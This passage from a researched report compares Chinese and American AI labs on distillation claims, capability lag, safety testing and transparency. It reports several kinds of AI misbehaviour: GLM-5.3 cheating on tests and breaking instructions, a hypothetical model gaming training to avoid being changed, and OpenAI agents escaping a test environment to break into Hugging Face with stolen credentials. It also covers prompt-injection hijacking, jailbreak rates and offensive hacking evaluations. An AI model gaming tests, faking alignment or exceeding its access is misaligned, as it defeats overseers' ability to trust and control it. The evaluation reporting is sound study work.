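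The accused labs have said little, and most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. None of the six companies in the agencies' September advisory responded when reporters asked for comment, according to The Next Web. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April memo "pure slander", as PC Gamer reports, and dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development. The Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral and common technique.

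Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method. It objects to fake accounts and covert collection, so the ministry's remark doesn't answer the charge. A blanket denial also gives outsiders nothing to check. The agencies are cautious about Beijing's role. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

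Critics outside China have two better arguments. The specialists Shen quotes say that copyright doesn't cover a model's output. If so, "theft" is the wrong word for what may be a breach of contract and, where someone paid with stolen credit cards, fraud. Others accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their models on writing and pictures without asking permission. The Decoder opens its article on Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft with "yes, you read that right". In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

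The hypocrisy affects how much sympathy the companies deserve and what rules would be fair, but it isn't evidence about what Moonshot or Alibaba did. The accusers' interests matter more for judging that. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues in its February post that distillation explains a good part of the Chinese labs' rapid progress and that this progress shouldn't count as a failure of the controls. That argument depends on the labs having gained a great deal from Claude, which is the claim Anthropic has published the least evidence for.

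### Evidence that could settle it

Anthropic could prove improper access without publishing its customers' data. It could show its logs to an independent auditor, who would check the links to particular employees and how Anthropic separated one lab's requests from another's. The forwarded requests are even simpler to test, because Kimi's customers have their own copies of what they asked. Anthropic could publish a scrambled code, or hash, for each request it received, and a customer could compute the same code from the saved text and look for a match. Moonshot would find it hard to explain a few dozen matches from unrelated customers.

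Proof that a lab trained on another model's answers has to come from the lab's data or from its model. DeepSeek or Alibaba could let an auditor search the post-training data for passages that Claude wrote on known dates. If they refused, an American company could give suspected accounts answers containing harmless markers, rare peculiarities that appear nowhere else, and later look for them in the lab's published weights. Anyone could repeat that search. The agencies already recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, though their aim is to make the answers less useful. Harmless markers would do less damage to customers suspected by mistake, who, as The Next Web notes, would get worse answers under the agencies' approach and never know.

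How much a model gained from distillation is the hardest thing to establish, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure it. The proper experiment is to train the same model twice, with and without the rival's answers, and compare the scores. Only the lab can do that with its own model, but others could run a smaller version with an open-weight base model. Anthropic says it has done research of this kind and found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no scores. The agencies also give no such measurement to support their statement that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese labs' strategy.

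Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a rough test of the accusations. EconoTimes reports that, according to the company's early findings in October, the safeguards cut the data distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. If Chinese labs depend on Claude as heavily as their accusers say, their progress should slow once they run out of Claude data, unless they can get enough from other American models. Models released in late 2026 aren't enough to judge by, because the labs may still have been training on answers they saved in the summer.

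## Testing capability and safety from outside

To find out whether Chinese labs progress more slowly without access to Claude's answers, outsiders first have to measure how far the labs' models trail American ones. The labs publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. But a lab can pick the benchmarks that suit its model, and the model's training data may include the questions and answers from the web, a problem called contamination.

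The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tried to avoid both problems when it evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April. It committed itself to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results. Two of the nine aren't public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a set that few outsiders could have seen. These are six of the nine results:

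| Benchmark | Task | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

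V4-Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 at mathematics and science but fell well behind on the two restricted tests. Contamination may have raised its scores on the public tests, but that can't fully explain the gap, because V4-Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. CAISI estimated that score from a sample, however. All three models scored above 90% at mathematics, so that test barely distinguished them. V4-Pro may simply be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks.

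### Keeping the conditions equal

Small changes in test conditions can change a model's score, and so can the scoring method. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. On one 41-task test described on the download page for *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu credits the model with every capability it showed in any of three revisions of a task. An outsider who ran only one revision would tend to get a lower score for the same model.

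For both DeepSeek and Zhipu, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It then checked that it could reproduce some of the developer's published scores, which makes it unlikely that a faulty set-up lowered the model's results. Using the weights also ensured that none of the answers came from Claude. Outside testers can only reach closed models through the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model at any time. SemiAnalysis therefore used fixed versions of closed models when comparing them with open ones.

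A model can also do better by working for longer, so CAISI gave every model the same budget on long tasks. Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. A model that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 1 million distinct ones, rereading them until the total reached 20 million, would use:

300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000

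That is just inside the limit of 1 million for PortBench.

CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek's V4-Pro with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose because no other American model came close to V4-Pro in both ability and price. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new text that the model reads ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), but less for text that it writes, so CAISI compared the total cost of tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

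### Turning scores into months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro means its odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

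The last step is to find an older American model of the same ability. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it performed more like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, which is longer than its chosen benchmarks suggest but shorter than the comparison with GPT-5 does.

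In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a simpler method. He took a model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its paid service 52 days after that date and published the weights 64 days after it. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, and it keeps growing until somebody publishes better weights. All three figures are correct, but they measure the lag at different dates.

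Estimates for hacking ability tend to be longer. Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and six to seven months behind the closed ones, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

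| Date (2026) | Source | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek | V4 | Reasoning | 3–6 |
| May | CAISI | V4-Pro | General | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models | General | 4 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
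| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in the estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but four to six on public ones. That fits CAISI's estimate of a long lag for V4-Pro, which is based partly on private tests. The estimates also cover different models, and K3.1 Pro came out half a year after V4-Pro.

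It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI's later estimate for hacking was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. But the average gap in general ability grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Months are also an imperfect measure, because if American labs double their pace, a Chinese model that stays three months behind falls further behind in ability.

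All these estimates compare released models. As Raschka notes, a lab may have reached the same score earlier with an unreleased one. Counting American labs' unreleased models would lengthen the gap, although Chinese labs may have some too.

### Hijacked agents and refusals

CAISI also tests whether attackers can hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by hiding instructions in messages the agents read. In September 2025, it reported that agents running an updated version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those running American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common method of getting around refusals, the same R1 model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese state narratives as the American models did.

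DeepSeek has since replaced those models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, except to anyone still running the old weights. They are also a poor guide to other Chinese labs. In July 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried to make it carry out four malicious tasks. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one against each model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

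CAISI then had software write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so a broader test might change the ranking.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and more often than American ones. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two evaluators therefore agree about practical hacking tasks, but CAISI's 30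 questions alone would make the model look much more cautious.

The comparison with American models also depends on filters. CAISI tested the American models' refusals with all the filters that ordinary customers get, but it tested GLM-5.2 without any added filter, as a company would get it by downloading the weights. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between those two options, but it doesn't show how Zhipu's own app would respond.

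### Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together, days before Moonshot published the model's weights. They turned off the American models' outer filters because a refusal would have hidden what a model could do (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3.

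The first test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Neither document explains the difference, but it is a good reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points.

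In the other test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-run company.

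The British institute, AISI, tested K3.1 Pro on three new, harder networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November, so the lag was four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

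Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, has attracted the most testers. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese-language 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI tested it on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is better evidence of the practical danger than a benchmark score, because the software was real and an ordinary criminal could afford the price.

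The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating is a problem for measurement as well as for safety, because a tester who checks only the final answer will count it as skill. Zhipu guards against cheating in some of its own tests by limiting which websites the model can reach.

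### A government judging a rival's product

Chinese labs have reason to doubt that CAISI is neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules. Findings that Chinese models lag could help the department argue that the rules work, and findings that the models are dangerous could help justify restricting their use. The government has since renamed the centre, and its duties, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

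But some of the published results favor Chinese models. In 2026 CAISI reported that V4-Pro was often cheaper than its nearest American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks. CAISI could have left these findings out if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

Officials can also affect what the public knows about a model by deciding when to publish test results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. That account suggests hesitation more than bias, but the public went without the results either way. Results can become outdated within months. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, and gave V4-Pro that title less than six months later.

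The best way to answer the objection is for someone else to repeat the work. Other evaluators have confirmed several of CAISI's findings about hacking. AISI's range of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro includes CAISI's estimate of about four months for GLM-5.2. CAISI and Epoch AI both ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in the field. AISI works for a close American ally, but Epoch AI is a private research group that has also published findings favourable to Chinese labs, including its check on DeepSeek's training costs.

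The estimate of eight months for V4-Pro is harder to confirm. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks, but not PortBench, because CAISI keeps its tasks secret to prevent contamination. The usual way to check a secret test is to give it to a second evaluator, which joint work such as the Kimi K3 assessment makes possible. A British run of PortBench on V4-Pro would be much more persuasive than a second American one. CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2 is also private, and no other evaluator has published a replication.

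Rival companies also test Chinese models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written entirely by Anthropic employees, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, but never past those of protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, and says that Zhipu ran a distillation campaign against Claude. Anthropic also designed the test and had good reason to prepare Claude for such attacks, so Claude's perfect score deserves some doubt. The GLM-5.3 result is easier to believe, because anyone can download the model and check, and because GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks or SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks.

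### Reading a model's reasoning

Refusal tests show what a model does, but safety researchers also want to know why. For instance, a model might reason about how its behavior in training will affect later models.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. A model that understood this but lacked the intended values could give the answer it expected to score well in order to protect the values it already had. Its developers would see good behaviour and conclude that training had worked.

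A model that behaves well for its own sake and one that behaves well to avoid being changed may give identical answers, but their reasoning traces may differ. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so a researcher can produce thousands of full traces and count how often, if ever, reasoning about avoiding change appears. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' raw traces from customers, partly to prevent distillation, so an outside researcher needs the company's help to do the same work on GPT or Claude.

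A trace is imperfect evidence, because what a model writes there doesn't always match what it does. R1, for example, sometimes planned a full answer in its trace and then refused. A passage about future models doesn't prove that the thought affected the answer, or that the model has stable goals of its own. Researchers with the weights can test whether the passage affected the answer by removing it, letting the model continue and seeing whether the answer changes. They can't run this test on GLM-5.3's original training, because only Zhipu has the records.

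### What people can do with the weights after a test

Zhipu temporarily withheld GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly done so before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with a downloaded copy of the model.

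Outsiders can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. Perplexity retrained R1 to discuss subjects it had refused, and the same approach works on refusals that protect the public. CAISI says its results for GLM-5.2 therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested what prompts alone could achieve and didn't test any version with the built-in safeguards removed.

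A bad result is thus more informative than a good one. If the released version helps with an attack, everyone who downloads it can get that help. A refusal shows only how the unmodified model behaves, which matters to a company using it for customer service but not to a determined attacker, who can modify it. Capability scores are also lower bounds, because someone could train the model further on hacking, give it better tools or let it work for longer than CAISI's budget allowed.

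Testers could get closer to the worst case by retraining the model themselves and then measuring what it can do. Even that would show only what one team achieved with its skill, money and time. A later team might do better, and AISI points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Anthropic or OpenAI can tighten a filter, close an account or take a model off sale, but these protections last only while the company keeps its weights secret.

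## Comparing what Chinese and American labs publish

A lab that keeps its model's weights secret retains control of the model, but outsiders then depend more on what the lab tells them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, mostly in system cards, which are the labs' own documents on a model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their models' weights and write more about engineering than about safety.

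Two indices grade AI companies on these matters, but neither has covered the newest American models yet, so some entries in the right-hand column describe a company's general practice or its older models.

| Item | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Secret |
| Architecture | Full description of V4; outsiders can read much of the rest from the files | Google and OpenAI gave no basic details of the 2025 models graded |
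| Training method | Detailed for V4; for the other two, mainly reports on earlier versions | General descriptions |
| Training data | Broad categories | Broad categories |
| Hardware | V4's report doesn't say which chips trained it | Anthropic and OpenAI don't say which chips trained which model |
| Compute | Outsiders can calculate it for V4 but had to guess Kimi's token count | The companies don't publish the inputs |
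| Reasoning traces | Complete, for anyone who runs the weights | OpenAI and Anthropic hide the raw text |
| Safety tests | No safety section for V4; hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | Tests for dangerous abilities, some by outsiders |
| Safety policy | DeepSeek and Zhipu have published no framework | All three companies publish one |
| Incidents | DeepSeek didn't answer questions about its open database | OpenAI and Anthropic report on misuse by customers |
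| Unreleased models | Very little | Companies announce some that the public can't use |

There are exceptions to the pattern of Chinese labs releasing their models' weights and American labs withholding them. ByteDance has not released the weights of the main models behind Doubao, and Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Among American labs, OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss-20b, IBM releases those of its Granite models, and Meta released those of Llama 4. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), another major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. On September 1, though, the four highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed, and the next four were open.

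### Design, training and data

DeepSeek describes how it built V4 in enough detail for another lab to imitate much of it. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of layers in the larger model (61), the number of selectable experts in each layer (384, of which six process any one token), and the settings that controlled how fast the model learned. DeepSeek also describes two fixes for instability during training and admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work.

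Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3's weights in July, along with some of the software it uses to run large models and agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Zhipu's documents are less up to date. On the download page for *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu asks researchers to cite a report on the older GLM-5. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu credits the improvement to post-training, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The GLM-5 report can't describe that extra training. But Zhipu does give its test settings on the download page, including the version number of the coding tool, and lists its changes to some of the tests, so outsiders can rerun the tests or object to the changes.

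Training data is the largest gap in what both Chinese and American labs publish. In V4's short model card, DeepSeek (2026) says it used public internet data and datasets licensed from other companies, but it names neither the websites nor the companies. Its researchers also produced questions and answers for later training, and a small portion of the data for that stage may have come from users' input. DeepSeek wrote "N/A" in the space for other models that V4 depends on. If it trained V4 on Claude's answers, the card is at best incomplete, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did. Nvidia offers its customers an August update of V4, and its page for that version, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, gives the collection method for the training data as "Undisclosed".

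Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Fuller disclosure is possible. A Swiss public consortium released a model's weights, data and training code. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM describes its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and lets auditors and others examine it. But neither the consortium nor IBM makes a leading model, and a leading lab has more to lose from disclosure, both to competitors and in copyright lawsuits.

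### How rarely developers name their training chips

In June 2026, Hugging Face published a study of 3,876 of the most downloaded models on its site. Its software searched each model's download page, paper and code for signs of a chip maker. It found signs of Nvidia in 1,581 models, or 41%, and no sign of any maker in at least 40%.

The true rate of disclosure is probably lower. The software treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence, but a developer may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Most of these models are also far from the frontier, so the result is of little use for judging any particular leading lab.

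Developers of closed models seem to disclose their training hardware less often. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones, and not all of that information came from the developers. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one sample consists of popular downloads and the other of notable models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which chips trained which model or in what proportion.

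Hugging Face found that Zhipu was the only well-known lab to disclose in its own documents that it had trained on Huawei chips. DeepSeek stated the type and number of chips it used for V3 but not for V4, perhaps because this information had become politically awkward.

### Dangers, incidents and unreleased models

DeepSeek's report on V4 has sections on Chinese writing, search and office work, but its table of contents lists none on safety. The model card doesn't mention safety tests either. Most of what the public knows about V4's ability to help hackers comes from government testers.

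Zhipu did more for GLM-5.3, publishing the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies examined it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the same period, Zhipu let people try a model called Ox Alpha without saying who had made it. Ox Alpha became popular before Zhipu confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Anonymous trials are a good way to get unbiased opinions, but they keep users from considering the developer's record.

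American labs more often disclose models that the public can't use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish regular reports on misuse of their models. These are useful, but they mostly cover other people's misconduct, and the company chooses which cases to include. Anthropic accused its Chinese competitors of distillation in one of these reports.

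### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 items worth a point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, chips and labour that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it and how the company supervises that use. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

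Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26, close to Meta's 31. All three belong to a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, so the other four, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, must have averaged about 41. The scores are based on models that are now old, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

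Publishing the weights earns one point out of 100. If it earned ten, DeepSeek would have 41 out of 109, level with the average of those four American companies. There is no correct number, because someone who wants to know whether a model refuses political questions would value the weights far more than someone who wants to know how the company treats its data labelers.

Releasing a model's weights also helps with a few other items, because anyone who has them can see the model's size and design. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google and OpenAI no points for basic information of this kind. But the 36 items on use favour companies that run their models as a service, since a developer can't watch what people do with a downloaded copy. These items account for most of the gap between American companies and the rest.

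The five developers of open models averaged roughly 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight developers of closed models. The open developers lead only because of IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and they generally scored much higher than the six for which the researchers had to collect the information, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American lab Anthropic. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect who wrote the reports.

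### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and asks a different question, how responsibly companies behave. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts, one of them a professor in Beijing, graded nine companies. These are the overall grades and three of the six subjects:

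| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies lost marks because none has published a full safety framework, a policy stating which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers described leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". But xAI, an American company, scored lower overall than Zhipu and Alibaba. Neither index graded Moonshot or MiniMax, one of which makes the best Chinese model.

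No indicator specifically covers publishing weights, architecture or training methods, though reviewers might count weights as support for outside safety research. One indicator covers protecting a model's safeguards from further training, which is extremely hard for a lab that publishes its weights. Two others cover answering the institute's questionnaire and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Zhipu answered the questionnaire, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

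DeepSeek's F is a fair comment on a company with no published safety policy, but it is a poor measure of secrecy, because outsiders know much more about V4's design than about GPT-6.2's. The index itself is only partly open. The institute publishes averages but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek.

### What strangers can check for themselves

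Outside researchers can use published weights to repeat a finding without the lab's permission. A system card may cover tests that only the lab could run, but readers mostly have to take the results on trust. In terms of the four grades of evidence, Chinese labs therefore make more measured claims possible, while American labs publish more named assertions.

Outside researchers could repeat the search that found traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's weights, but only OpenAI could run the same search on GPT-6.2.

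Repeating a test isn't always simple, however. Hugging Face cites an Epoch AI comparison in which Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company hosted it. The hosts ran the same model on different hardware and software. Testers can avoid this problem by running the weights privately, if they can afford the hardware. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's files as 1.56 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 20 of them. In practice, the outsiders who can check K3 are mostly companies, governments and well-funded laboratories.

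Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model and didn't publish the weights, but it did tell the public about a dangerous ability. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for some of them at under $50 a run. Software makers could confirm the individual flaws, but people without access to the model couldn't check how often it failed or how much help it had.

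Not all American labs publish as much. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

Outsiders can also check some things about a closed model themselves, since anyone can pay to use it and record what it does. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a comparison of how leading models behave as agents, in which open-weight models did worst. Governments sometimes get earlier access. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request so that officials could assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Evaluators working inside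 a lab may see even more.

Model weights are most useful for answering questions about the model itself. For example, they are better than any system card for finding out whether a refusal comes from training or from a filter. But they reveal almost nothing about what a company noticed during training, whom it warned or which models it is holding back. Even an unverified statement from the company has some value on those questions, because it can later be shown to be false.

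The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Critics could see the change because the companies had published the earlier pledges. DeepSeek has never published a safety framework, so critics couldn't tell if it abandoned one.

### Whether Chinese labs will keep publishing weights

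A lab that trails its competitors has a good commercial reason to give its models away, since free weights attract developers who would otherwise pay the market leader. That reason weakens as the lab catches up. So far Moonshot has kept publishing, even after K3.1 Pro came close to the top of Artificial Analysis's index.

Labs can become less open over time, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, and it sold its next model, GPT-3, only as a service. Zhipu's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 resembles the GPT-2 delay, but Zhipu may not go on to withhold the weights of later models. A lab can also publish weights with conditions attached. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such a condition protects the lab's business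 without hindering researchers.

The national government's attitude is harder to predict. The Beijing Municipal Government promoted K3 on its English website, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, and said that the weights would follow. But a city's promotion of a local company is weak evidence of what the national government would do with a model it considered valuable for war or espionage.

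In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security, though it later lifted the restriction. The department could suspend the model because Anthropic ran it on its own servers. To block an open-weight model, Chinese officials would have to act before the lab uploaded the weights, and they could do so when assessing AI services, as they already do for many before launch. Outsiders might never learn of such an order, since they would see only that the weights hadn't appeared, and the lab could give commercial reasons for that.

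If DeepSeek stopped releasing its models' weights, researchers could go on studying existing copies of V4 for years, because its MIT licence lets people use, change and share it freely. But V4 would soon be outdated, and researchers could examine DeepSeek's newest model only by sending prompts to its servers. They couldn't then tell a filter from the model's own refusals or look for traces of DeepSeek's chips. Unless DeepSeek began to publish safety tests and a safety policy at the same time, they would know less about its newest model than they now know about Claude.

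## Comparing insiders, the press, courts and regulators

A lab chooses which weights and documents to publish, but it has less control over what its employees tell outsiders, what reporters find out, or what a judge or regulator orders it to hand over. These people can reveal some of what the lab leaves unpublished.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

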